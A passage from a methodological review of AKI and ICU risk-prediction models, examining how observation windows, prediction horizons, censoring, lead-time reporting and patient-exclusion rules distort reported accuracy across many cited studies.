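| Surgery, low blood oxygen | 5 minutes | 0.635 | 60 minutes | 0.625 |

More history improved predictions for some outcomes and slightly worsened them for others. Average performance hardly changed across the eight intensive care outcomes, which include moderate and severe AKI. A test using an hour of monitor traces is little evidence of whether two days of creatinine results predict better than one day, so the experiment still needs repeating with laboratory data and windows of hours or days. The results do undermine the idea that a longer window always raises accuracy, which the 12 studies in the review might suggest.

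### Three settings for AKI

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test for AKI. They trained models on MIMIC-III in three settings and left out anyone who already had AKI during the observation window. The scores are for their best model, a neural network that weights the predictors by importance:

| Setting | Observation window | Prediction window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 24 hours | Next 24 hours | 0.832 |
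| 2 | First 24 hours | Next 6 days | 0.826 |
| 3 | First 48 hours | Next 5 days | 0.858 |

Only the prediction window changes between settings 1 and 2, so comparing them shows the effect of the horizon. From setting 2 to setting 3, the AUROC rises by 0.03, and it also rises for all five of the other models Chen and colleagues tested. They attribute the rise to the extra day of data, but the prediction is also made a day later, the prediction window is a day shorter, and the patients differ because setting 3 excludes everyone who developed AKI on the second day.

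Another of their results helps to separate these effects. They also trained the network to predict the day on which AKI would begin:

| Time from prediction to onset | AUROC, setting 2 | AUROC, setting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 hours | 0.732 | 0.752 |
| 24–48 hours | 0.704 | 0.709 |
| 48–72 hours | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| 72–96 hours | 0.532 | 0.528 |
| 96–120 hours | 0.519 | 0.513 |

At the same distance from onset, the extra day of data raises the AUROC by at most 0.02. But for AKI that begins on the third day of the stay, the AUROC is 0.704 when the network predicts at hour 24 and 0.752 when it predicts at hour 48. Being closer to the event seems to matter more than having a longer history. This comparison is rough because the patients differ and the network chose among six days in one setting and five in the other. To isolate the window's effect, researchers could take patients who are free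 of AKI at hour 48 and make predictions for the same five days twice, once from hours 24 to 48 and once from the whole stay so far.

### A later window after cardiac arrest

*Evaluating the effectiveness of a sliding window technique in machine learning models* (2024) has a similar problem. It covers 2,331 intensive care patients after a cardiac arrest, of whom 684 died in the unit. The researchers trained separate models on six windows at different points in the stay and compared them with a model that used the first 24 hours. The best window ran from hour 30 to hour 42, with an AUROC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 77%. (Predicting that everyone survives would be right for 71%.)

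The researchers conclude that choosing a better window improves prediction and can save time. Their best window is half as long as the standard one, but the model that uses it predicts at hour 42, which is 18 hours later than the standard model. By then some patients have shown clear signs of recovery or decline, and the sickest may already have died. The improvement may therefore come partly from predicting later, and not only from recent data being more useful than a long record. A fairer comparison would be with a model that also predicts at hour 42 but uses all 42 hours of data.

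### When the testing itself is a predictor

The invented man's first three creatinine samples are about a day apart, but the fourth comes only 12 hours after the third, perhaps because a doctor had noticed his low urine output. A model that received the order for that extra test as an input could raise his predicted risk before the laboratory had analysed the sample. Test counts, the time since the last test and missing-value indicators also carry information about doctors' decisions to test. They often improve accuracy in the hospital that supplied the training data, but an alert based on them may be of little use to the doctor who ordered the test.

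The signs of a doctor's concern also depend on local routine. Suppose one hospital measures creatinine once a day, or twice if a doctor is concerned, while another measures it twice a day in every patient. A model trained at the first hospital would treat every patient at the second as a cause for concern.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how well this information transfers. The models predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike began with mainly the latest values, then added trajectories (the trend, variability and severity of each measurement over the 48 hours), and then added observation patterns (when and how often staff took measurements). Pike trained the models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and tested them separately on 21,682 later patients from the same Boston hospital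 and 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals.

| Predictors | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| With trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| With trajectories and observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved predictions in both Boston and eICU. Every prediction came at hour 48, so a later prediction time cannot explain the gain. This is good evidence that a measurement's history adds information beyond its latest value. Observation patterns helped in Boston but did not clearly help in eICU, and they made predictions there slightly worse when Pike gave each hospital equal weight.

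Transfer in the other direction, from eICU to Boston, worked better. Observation patterns improved the performance of models trained on eICU, both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that a model trained on many hospitals learns what testing indicates under a range of routines, though the databases differ in other ways that could explain the result.

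Pike then removed about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements, without retraining the models. One version kept measurements spread across the 48 hours, and another kept the same number chosen at random. The score was the log loss, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened; lower is better. Compared with the random selection, spreading the measurements out lowered the log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the model with trajectories alone. Removing the final 12 hours raised it by 0.032 and 0.007 respectively, compared with removing as many measurements at random. The changes of 0.043 and 0.032 are large next to the 0.006 improvement from observation patterns in Boston, so a change in when staff take measurements could wipe out that benefit.

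Retraining on the thinned records restored the advantage of observation patterns, but the retrained models did worse on complete records. A hospital may have to retrain such a model each time it changes its testing routine. Observation patterns seem even less useful for AKI. Pike cites a 2026 study of AKI in intensive care in which these patterns added little once the model had the trajectories.

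## How far ahead the outcome is counted

The length of the prediction window changes how common the outcome is, even when the patients stay the same. Suppose that in each hour 0.5% of the patients who are still free of AKI develop it. The share who develop it within *h* hours is then 1 − 0.995^*h*. Suppose also that a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8 at every horizon:

| Prediction window | Patients who develop AKI | Positive predictive value |
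|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.0% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 11.3% | 34% |
| 48 hours | 21.4% | 52% |

The model separates cases from controls equally well in all three rows, but only about one alert in nine is correct with the six-hour window, compared with slightly more than half with the 48-hour window. A hospital that compared two models by precision alone would tend to pick the one with the longer window.

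A predicted risk also means little without its horizon. If the hourly risk is constant, a 12.5% risk within 24 hours is equivalent to a 23% risk within 48 hours (1 − 0.875²). A unit that replaced a 24-hour model with a 48-hour one and kept its alert threshold would get many more alerts about the same patients.

Longer prediction windows also produce more positive rows per patient. With a prediction every six hours, an onset late in the stay produces one positive row with a six-hour window, four with a 24-hour window and eight with a 48-hour window. The algorithm gets more positive examples, but they come from the same few patients.

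### Accuracy close to onset

Ranking patients by risk usually gets easier as the onset approaches, because the warning signs build up. The invented man has clear signs at hour 54 but hardly any at hour 30. A long prediction window counts him as a case at both times, so the model has to identify him at hour 30 with little to go on. Short windows are also difficult, because a patient whose kidneys fail an hour after the window closes counts as a control but looks almost exactly like a case.

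In published results, the first effect tends to be stronger. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind published a recurrent neural network that predicted acute kidney injury (AKI) in hospital patients and updated its prediction every six hours. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* gives its AUROC for three horizons. *Artificial intelligence and predictive models for early detection of acute kidney injury* does the same for an earlier model by Koyner and colleagues (2018), which predicted stage 2 AKI. *Predicting in-hospital outcomes of patients with acute kidney injury* predicts dialysis and death in 137,084 Chinese patients who already had AKI.

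| Outcome | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI (DeepMind) | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.914 | |
| Stage 2 AKI (Koyner) | 0.90 | 0.87 | | |
| Dialysis, in patients with AKI | 0.883 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.780 |
| Death, in patients with AKI | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.931 |

The declines are mostly small, but these windows are cumulative, so onsets in the next few hours, which are the easiest to predict, count in every column and raise the scores for the longer horizons. To measure how well a model predicts AKI two days ahead, researchers have to score it separately by time to onset.

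Dong, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury (AKI)*, predicted stage 2 or 3 AKI, defined by creatinine, in 16,863 patients aged from one month to 21 years in intensive care at three hospitals. They gave each control a random time in the stay as a substitute for onset. They trained the model only on data from 48 to 24 hours before onset. Its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 over that period but fell to 0.85 closer to onset, probably because the model had no training examples from the final day and so had not learned the stronger signs present in those hours.

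In a larger experiment with similar results, *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained five types of algorithm on records that ended 0, 48 or 72 hours before the onset of acute kidney injury (AKI). They tested each model every 12 hours over the last three days before onset. In MIMIC-IV, a transformer (a neural network that relates all the entries in a record to one another) trained on data up to onset improved from an AUROC of 0.732 at 72 hours before onset to 0.981 at onset. The same network trained on data that ended 72 hours before onset stayed between 0.681 and 0.695. An LSTM trained on data with the same 72-hour gap got worse as AKI approached, falling from 0.738 to 0.513, close to chance.

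Lee and colleagues suggest that models with shorter horizons may therefore give more reliable warnings when they run continuously. This suggestion needs caution because the study required a stay of at least 96 hours for AKI cases but only 24 for controls, which excludes the many patients whose AKI begins in the first days of intensive care. Only 273 of the 5,623 MIMIC-IV patients had AKI. The score of 0.981 at onset is also closer to detection than to prediction. A safer conclusion is that a model that will run throughout the stay should train on rows from all times before onset, including the last few hours.

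Accurate predictions close to onset help the patient less, though. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that the kidney damage begins about 48 hours before doctors can diagnose AKI. A warning two hours before creatinine crosses the limit may come too late to prevent much of that damage. With more time, doctors can start kidney-protective care or postpone a scan that uses contrast dye. In the study by Dong and colleagues, 79% of the correctly flagged patients received a potentially harmful drug between the model's warning and the onset of AKI. It is unknown how many of those drugs doctors could have avoided, or how much AKI that would have prevented.

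### Onsets inside the gap

A gap between the observation window and the prediction window keeps late warnings from counting as successes and helps keep measurements that define the outcome out of the predictors. But some patients will develop acute kidney injury (AKI) during the gap, and researchers have to decide how to handle their data.

Take the unit where 0.5% of patients develop AKI each hour, and put a six-hour gap before a 24-hour prediction window. In 1,000 rows, about 30 have an onset in the gap, 110 have one in the window and 860 have neither. Suppose that some warning sign, such as a fall in urine output, is present in 60% of the first group, 30% of the second and 5% of the third. That makes 18, 33 and 43 rows with the sign. What an algorithm learns about the sign depends on the rule for the gap:

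| Rows with an onset in the gap | Learned risk when the sign is present |
|---|---|
| Labelled "no" | 33 / 94 = 35% |
| Dropped | 33 / 76 = 43% |
| Labelled "yes" | 51 / 94 = 54% |

Labelling these rows "no" is the most harmful option. It affects only about 3% of the controls, but they are the patients nearest to AKI, so the algorithm learns to count the clearest warning signs partly as evidence against AKI. Dropping the rows avoids false labels but removes the imminent cases from both training and testing. The model will still be used on such patients in practice, and its developers will not have checked the risks it gives them.

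Labelling cases "yes" even when the outcome follows almost immediately means starting the prediction window at the prediction time. Researchers who do this can still require timely warnings by not counting late alerts when they test the model. They then use the label to record what happens to the patient, and the test to judge whether the warning came early enough.

Dropping predictions that are followed by an onset in the gap loses fewer cases when the model predicts repeatedly. If a model runs every six hours with a two-hour gap and a 24-hour window, an onset in the gap after one prediction falls in the window of the previous prediction. The exceptions are patients whose AKI begins in the gap after their first prediction.

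### Patients who leave or die before the window closes

A longer prediction window also extends past the end of more stays. Researchers can count patients who leave before the window ends as controls, exclude them, or use a time-to-event model, which follows each patient for as long as data are available.

Suppose that 1,000 patients are free of AKI at the prediction time. Over the next 48 hours 150 develop it in the unit, 400 leave without it and 450 stay without it. The three methods give different risks:

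| Method | Risk of AKI within 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Count the 400 as controls | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |
| Exclude the 400 | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Follow the 400 until they leave | About 20% |

The first figure is the chance that AKI will begin in the unit within 48 hours. Excluding the 400 patients raises the figure because it removes only patients without AKI, while those who develop it stay in the data even if they leave the unit an hour later. It also selects patients using information that is unavailable at prediction time.

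The third figure comes from censoring. A patient who leaves after 20 hours without AKI counts as AKI-free for those hours, and the calculation assumes that the patient's later risk would have matched that of similar patients who stayed. If AKI and departures both happen at constant rates, the result is 20%, the risk if nobody left. This assumption is doubtful in intensive care because doctors discharge patients who are getting better.

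Albu, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared such choices on real records in *Comparison of static and dynamic random forests models for EHR data*, though for bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins rather than AKI. They used 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital and predicted infection within seven days. In the week after the first prediction, 1.3% of the periods led to infection and 2.7% to death or palliative care, while 63.4% ended in discharge or removal of the catheter. Models with a yes-or-no label, which counted everyone without an infection as a control, performed about as well as models that treated death and discharge as separate outcomes, and all had an AUROC of about 0.74 at the first prediction. Models that censored patients at death or discharge predicted 1.2 to 1.6 times as many infections as occurred, and their AUROC was about 0.01 lower.

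A plain label works well for predicting whether the event will happen during the stay, as long as the hospital would record the event if it happened. AKI can go unrecorded when nobody tests the patient's creatinine.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, applied censoring to AKI itself. From MIMIC-IV they predicted the time until stage 2 AKI, by creatinine and by urine output, and censored patients when they left the ICU or died there. Their network generates possible onset times. During training, the method cuts off each generated time at the hour the patient left before comparing it with the record. A naive version of the network treated the hour of leaving as the onset of AKI. The table compares both versions with a more conventional time-to-event model that also handles censoring, using Brier scores for either kind of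 AKI. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Horizon | Naive network | Network with censoring | Conventional model with censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| 12 hours | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 24 hours | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 48 hours | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

The advantage over the naive network grows with the horizon, as expected, since more patients leave before a longer window closes. But the naive network is a weak baseline, because most AKI researchers who ignore early departures make a different error, labelling those patients as controls, and the experiment does not test that approach. In this version of the Brier score, a patient who leaves before the horizon adds no error, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores. Jonkers and colleagues warn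 against reading the results as estimates of AKI after discharge, because patients' unmeasured severity may affect both when they leave and whether they develop AKI.

A patient who dies at hour 10 of a 24-hour window, before meeting the AKI criteria, becomes a control under the plain rule. If many of the sickest patients die this way, an algorithm can learn to associate extreme illness with a lower risk of AKI. That association holds for recorded AKI, but acting on it would be dangerous. Researchers can predict death as a separate outcome, as Albu and colleagues did, or combine it with AKI. MIMIC-IV often has later creatinine results for patients who move to an ordinary ward, so researchers who define AKI by creatinine can follow many of them beyond the ICU.

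### A 24-hour model, window by window and patient by patient

Hourani and colleagues made most of these choices explicit. Their model uses a 12-hour observation window, a two-hour gap and a 24-hour prediction window. It runs every six hours, so it updates at most twice in a nurse's 12-hour shift. They define AKI by creatinine, urine output or dialysis and remove all windows after the first onset. They trained the model on earlier MIMIC-IV patients and most regions of eICU, and tested it on Boston patients from 2020 to 2022 and on seven eICU hospitals in the US Northeast. The main article does not explain how they labelled stays that ended before the 24-hour prediction window did.

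| | Training data (cross-validation) | Boston, 2020–2022 | Northeast hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU stays | 51,833 | 3,346 | 2,993 |
| Windows with AKI | 11.9% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity, by window | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Precision, by window | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AKI events detected more than 6 hours ahead | | 30.6% | 32.8% |
| More than 12 hours ahead | | 24.4% | 27.3% |
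| More than 18 hours ahead | | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| More than 24 hours ahead | | 16.0% | 19.4% |

The lower rows show that fewer than one in three AKI events came with more than six hours' warning, and fewer than one in five with more than 24. This contradicts Hourani and colleagues' description of the sensitivity as identifying about three in four impending AKI events 24 hours in advance.

The two sets of figures count different things. Sensitivity is the share of "yes" windows that the model flags. With urine output included, the invented man's onset comes at hour 36. That hour falls within the prediction windows for hours 12, 18, 24 and 30, so he supplies four "yes" windows. If the model flagged only the last, its sensitivity on his windows would be 25%, but it would still have detected his AKI, with a lead time of six hours. A patient whose AKI begins at hour 15 supplies only one "yes" window,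 at hour 12, so the model could not give more than three hours' warning.

Suppose that 100 patients develop AKI. Seventy develop it three hours after their first prediction, so they have one "yes" window each, and the model flags 52 of these 70 windows. The other 30 patients have four "yes" windows each, at 21, 15, 9 and 3 hours before onset, and the model flags the last three for every patient. Its sensitivity by window is (52 + 90) / 190 = 75%, but it warns only 30 of the 100 patients more than six hours before onset.

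Something like this probably happened in the real data. Because predictions are six hours apart, at most one of a patient's windows can lie within six hours of onset. If every Boston patient with AKI had had four "yes" windows, the 30.6% with an early warning could have contributed at most four flagged windows each and the rest at most one. Sensitivity by window could then have been no higher than

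(0.306 × 4 + 0.694 × 1) / 4 = 48%.

The reported value is 76%. Unless the count of events includes patients whom the count of windows leaves out, many patients must therefore have had fewer than four windows because their AKI began soon after the predictions started. For these patients, an earlier first prediction might give much more warning, but a better algorithm would not.

The same difference in counting affects the estimate of clinical value. Hourani and colleagues set the alert threshold at a risk of 12.5%, which implies that a false alarm does one seventh as much harm as a correct alert does good. They calculate a net benefit (the share of correct alerts minus a seventh of the share of false ones) of 0.109 in the later Boston patients, compared with 0.053 for treating everyone as high-risk. In this calculation, an alert three hours before onset counts as much as one 20 hours before.

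The alert rate also depends on which days it is averaged over. The researchers report 0.19 alerts per patient per day in Boston. But the model's sensitivity and specificity, together with the frequency of AKI, imply that it flags about 30% of windows. At four predictions a day, that would be about 1.2 alerts for each day the model runs. The published rate probably averages the alerts over the whole stay, including days after AKI, when the model no longer made predictions.

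### Lead time and the 48-hour claim

Counting events instead of windows gives each patient's acute kidney injury (AKI) more equal weight. Lyu and colleagues define event recall as the share of AKI events with at least one alarm in the preceding 24 hours, and alarm precision as the share of alarms with an AKI event in the following 24 hours. Their model updates its risk estimate every five minutes, so they silence it for eight hours after each alarm to avoid counting one warning many times. Event recall should be reported with lead times, because an alarm five minutes before onset counts as a success.

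A model's prediction horizon can easily be mistaken for its lead time, as with DeepMind's model for acute kidney injury (AKI). DeepMind developed the model on the records of 703,782 adults in the care of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and defined AKI by creatinine alone. At a threshold that gave two false alerts for every correct one, the model predicted 55.8% of AKI episodes, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead. *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury* adds that fewer than 3% of inpatients had an alert on a given day, but describes the 55.8% as AKI predicted "48 hours in advance". "Up to 48 hours" includes warnings of only a few hours, so the 55.8% alone does not show how many patients had a full day's warning.

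Hourani and colleagues compare their model's 79% with DeepMind's 55.8% and conclude that theirs detects more cases, although the first figure is a share of windows and the second a share of episodes. They do caution that differences in horizon, definition and scoring make such comparisons only a rough guide.

A median lead time can also overstate how much warning a model gives, because researchers usually calculate it only for the patients the model flagged. Dong and colleagues report a median of 30 hours for stage 2 or 3 AKI. Their model flagged 58% of those patients by six hours before onset, so only about half of that share, or 29% of all patients with stage 2 or 3 AKI, had at least 30 hours' warning. The model had flagged 16% by 48 hours before onset.

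Frequent early alerts lengthen the lead time, and a model that flagged everyone on admission would have the longest. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 models with horizons of 24 or 48 hours. One 48-hour model had median lead times of 54 to 90 hours in other hospitals, where only 24.1% of its positive predictions were correct. More than half of its successful first alerts came over 48 hours before the injury, too early to count as correct under its own horizon. A commercial model from the records company Epic, also with a 48-hour horizon, had a median lead time of 21.6 hours before stage 1 acute kidney injury. None of the 13 studies tested whether acting on the alerts improved patients' outcomes, so they don't show how many hours of warning are enough.

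## Who is left out

Researchers rarely train a risk model on every patient in a database. Nie and colleagues began with 85,242 ICU admissions and kept 18,419, or 22%. They removed children, repeat stays, stays under 48 hours, records with more than 40% of the core vital signs missing, and people with end-stage kidney disease. Rules like these determine what the model can learn and which patients its scores describe. In a hospital, the software will also score the kinds of patient its developers removed, unless someone programs it to exclude them.

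One test of an exclusion rule is whether staff could apply it at the prediction time. In their guide to data extraction, Albu and colleagues advise researchers never to choose patients using data from after that time, for instance by leaving out those who later died. Selecting "cardiac patients" by discharge codes raises the same problem, because nobody had those codes during the stay. Albu and colleagues suggest using codes from earlier admissions, or starting the predictions when a patient reaches the cardiology ward.

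For a model that predicts AKI at hour 24, the usual rules compare as follows:

| Exclusion rule | When staff can check it | Patients removed |
|---|---|---|
| AKI already present | Hour 24, given a baseline | Those whose kidneys failed early |
| Long-term dialysis or kidney transplant | Admission | Those with the worst chronic kidney disease |
| An earlier ICU stay | Admission | Returning patients |
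| A later ICU stay | After discharge | Those who get worse again |
| ICU stay under 24 hours | Hour 24 | Deaths and quick recoveries on day 1 |
| ICU stay under 48 hours | Hour 48 | Deaths and quick recoveries on days 1 and 2 |
| No creatinine result on day 1, 2 or 3 | End of day 3 | Early deaths, early discharges and patients whom doctors stopped testing |
| Too much missing data | Hour 24, or discharge if researchers count over the whole stay | Lightly monitored patients |

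A hospital can apply a rule that keeps only each person's first ICU stay, because it can check its own records for an earlier one. In the current release of MIMIC-IV, this rule removes 29,092 of the 94,458 stays, or 31%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* uses benchmark datasets from MIMIC-III and eICU that instead exclude any hospital admission with more than one ICU stay. A doctor cannot apply that rule during the first ICU stay of an admission, because they cannot know whether there will be another.

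*Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) describes a model that uses data from the first 24 hours of an ICU stay to predict whether it will last more than four days. The researchers excluded patients who died in the unit, returned within 48 hours of leaving or stayed more than 21 days, although none of these outcomes is known at hour 24. The stays of more than 21 days are also the clearest examples of the long stays the model is meant to predict. The researchers describe the remaining patients as representative of the wider ICU population, but suggest including the excluded groups in future work to measure the effect.

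### From 76,540 admissions to 30,269

Kamel Rahimi and colleagues report enough numbers to trace most of their selection. Their model uses data from day 1 to predict AKI on days 2 and 3. These are the figures for the version whose baseline comes from before intensive care but leaves out the final week:

| Step | Admissions |
|---|---|
| All ICU admissions in their release of MIMIC-IV | 76,540 |
| Adults' first ICU stays, with creatinine results on days 1, 2 and 3 and no long-term dialysis or transplant | 44,410 |
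| After removing AKI on day 1 | 30,269 |
| With AKI on day 2 or 3 | 5,057 |

The first set of rules removes 32,130 admissions, or 42%. The researchers don't give counts for each rule, so it is unclear how many patients they excluded because a creatinine result was missing on one of the three days. They acknowledge that requiring a result on all three days may bias the selection.

They also report that AKI occurred in 13,995 of the 44,410 admissions. This is more likely the number with AKI on day 1, although it sounds like the total over all three days. Subtracting all 13,995 leaves 30,415 admissions, only 146 more than the final cohort. If 13,995 were the three-day total, 13,995 − 5,057 = 8,938 admissions would have had AKI on day 1, and removing them would have left 35,472.

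On that reading, about 19,000 of the 44,410 admissions had AKI within three days. Nearly three quarters of these had it on day 1, and the rest are the only AKI cases the model learns from.

If a hospital ran this model on every patient at hour 24, about six in ten would belong to groups the developers had excluded. Patients with AKI on day 1 would probably get high predicted risks, because creatinine is among the model's strongest predictors. Their doctors would often know about the AKI already. They might want to know who will get worse and who will recover, but the model has had no examples to learn this from. Patients on long-term dialysis would probably set off alerts too, since their creatinine is high even on an ordinary day.

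### Selecting patients by what happens later

Patients who die, recover quickly or stop having blood tests are harder to deal with, because at hour 24 they may look just like patients who stayed in the data. Suppose researchers require a creatinine result on each of the first three days, and two groups of patients are free of AKI at hour 24.

The first group is 200 people recovering from routine surgery. On day 2, 120 leave without AKI and have no further tests, while 12 of the other 80 develop AKI. The second group is 100 people in shock (dangerously low blood pressure). Forty die on day 2, 30 of them after AKI has begun, and 24 of the 60 survivors develop AKI.

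| | Recovering from surgery | In shock |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among everyone present at hour 24 | 12 / 200 = 6% | 54 / 100 = 54% |
| Risk among those with tests on all three days | 12 / 80 = 15% | 24 / 60 = 40% |

A model trained on the selected patients would overestimate the risk for people who are doing well and underestimate it for the sickest. A test set selected by the same rule would have the same distortion, so the model would appear well calibrated on it.

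The invented man meets this rule because he has blood tests on all three days. If he had died at hour 47, the researchers would have excluded him, even though his urine output had met the KDIGO criteria since hour 36.

Short stays are common, and some end in death. In *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model*, 304 admissions to a medical ICU ended within 24 hours, 52% in death and 48% in a move to a ward. *SurvBench* (2025), a shared program for preparing hospital data, removes MIMIC-IV stays under 24 hours by default, on the grounds that they are often transfers or administrative errors. Many may be, but the rule also removes the patients who died soonest.

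Requiring a minimum stay does little harm if the required period ends when the model makes its prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) predicts death in hospital from the first 24 hours of vital signs, and excludes 13,502 of 65,283 first ICU admissions because they lasted less than 24 hours. The model would not be used for those patients, since they had died or left the unit before it could make a prediction.

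A long minimum stay excludes patients who die or leave early. *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* is an extreme case. It examines how different organ failures relate to death, and requires at least seven days in intensive care. Only 7,871 of the 200,859 eICU stays met all its criteria, and it excluded 65,459 because the patient died or left before day 7. Any result for the first days therefore applies only to patients who would still be in the unit a week later.

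### Six hours' difference in the minimum stay

In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, Van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a small change in the minimum stay. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data in HiRID, a Swiss database, once excluding stays under 30 hours and once excluding only stays under 24 hours.

| Algorithm | AUROC, stays of at least 30 hours | AUROC, stays of at least 24 hours |
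|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| Transformer | 0.849 | 0.882 |

The six-hour change moved every score by more than 0.03, whereas the algorithms differed by about 0.01 within each version. The recurrent network's AUPRC also rose, from 0.394 to 0.461, though a change in the death rate could account for some of the increase.

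Van de Water and colleagues prefer the 30-hour rule. They attribute the higher scores under the 24-hour rule to leakage, because some patients in that version were already dead or about to die when the model made its prediction. Predicting such deaths is easy and of little use. But at hour 24 nobody can tell which patients will still be in the unit at hour 30, so a hospital could apply only the 24-hour rule. Researchers can keep everyone present at hour 24 and score deaths in the next six hours separately to show how much of the accuracy comes from those deaths.

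In *Dynamic machine learning architecture integrating time-phased predictions for acute kidney injury*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of removing early deaths. They studied 401 patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. One model predicts acute kidney injury from data collected before ECMO begins, and the other uses data from the first four hours of treatment. The researchers removed 30 patients who died within 24 hours of starting ECMO, although these deaths could not be known in advance when using either model.

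The researchers then removed another 38 patients who had died within 48 hours, and the models ranked the remaining patients about as well as before. This suggests that deaths on the second day had little effect on the measured accuracy. It does not show how the models would perform on the 30 patients who died first, because the researchers never put them back. The study is also too small to detect a modest change. The second model's AUROC on its 106 validation patients was 0.803 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.889).

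Outside intensive care, *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies such a rule to people with asthma, excluding anyone who died or started a drug for severe asthma during follow-up. The researchers acknowledge that this can bias the data towards milder disease and weaken the links between the predictors and the worst outcomes.

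### When the AKI was already there

Staff can check at hour 24 whether a patient already has AKI, but the answer depends on the baseline creatinine. Researchers would exclude the hypothetical patient if they used his pre-admission value as the baseline, but count him as a new case if they used his first value in the unit.

Patients who arrive with AKI but are counted as new cases can make a model look better than it is, because their blood tests may already show the injury. Suppose a test set has 150 patients labelled as new cases, but 50 of them arrived with AKI. If the model flags 45 of those 50 and only 50 of the other 100, its overall sensitivity is 95 / 150 = 63%. Its sensitivity for the truly new cases, which it was built to predict, is 50%.

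The opposite error removes people who have no acute injury. A 68-year-old man with stable chronic kidney disease might have a usual creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. If the database has no earlier result for him, back-calculation gives a baseline of 1.05 and a ratio of 1.71, so he appears to arrive with AKI. Researchers can lose many people with chronic kidney disease this way, even if they meant to keep them.

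The choice of baseline affects which patients are left out. When Kamel Rahimi and colleagues added the final week before intensive care to the baseline, their cohort grew from 30,269 to 31,586 admissions and the number of new AKI cases rose from 5,057 to 5,473. The net gain of 416 cases was 32% of the net gain of 1,317 admissions, whereas 16.7% of the original cohort had AKI. This would be expected if patients who already had AKI re-entered the cohort and were counted as new cases. The figures don't prove this, because the new baseline also changed the labels of patients who were in both versions.

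A model can still rank patients well under different creatinine baselines. The ICU model in *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* had an AUROC above 0.82 in every cohort with every baseline its developers tried. It predicts only stage 2 and 3 AKI, which requires a larger rise in creatinine than stage 1, so small errors in the baseline may matter less.

Models that run every hour can also leave out patients with the earliest onsets. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* describes an AKI model that makes predictions from the first hour in intensive care, but its developers excluded every stay in which AKI began within six hours. In use, staff cannot know at hour 2 that a patient's AKI will begin at hour 5, so the model would score this patient several times before the onset, even though its developers never tested it on such patients.

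Some researchers also exclude patients with chronic kidney disease who do not need dialysis. *Admission-based predictors of in-hospital AKI in HFrEF* reports the effect of a similar restriction in hospital patients with heart failure, most of whom were probably not in intensive care. The model's AUROC was 0.81 in all patients and 0.79 in those whose kidneys had filtered well beforehand, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AUPRC fell from 0.47 to 0.38, at least partly because AKI was rarer in the restricted group. Although the AUROCs were similar, the restriction greatly changed whom the model was tested on, removing 69 of the 118 AKI cases. In the full group, 71% of AKI cases began within 24 hours of admission, and excluding patients with AKI on day 1 would have removed all of those cases.

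### Patients with too few tests

Researchers who need a second creatinine result often exclude everyone without one. Hinson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, compared this with three alternatives. Their data covered 1,124,017 visits to five US emergency departments, and only 34.5% had another creatinine test within 72 hours of the patient leaving the department. The researchers trained models to predict new or worsening AKI in that period. They tried four methods for the untested visits:

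- They left them out.
- They labelled them all as having no AKI.
- They filled in likely outcomes using a preliminary model, a method called multiple imputation.
- They left them out but gave more weight to tested patients who resembled them. If patients of some kind had a one in four chance of a second test, for example, each one tested would count as four.

| Method for untested visits | AUROC, tested visits | Average predicted risk, tested | Average predicted risk, untested |
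|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.82 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Labelled as no AKI | 0.80 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.82 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Weighting | 0.81 | 5.0% | 2.1% |

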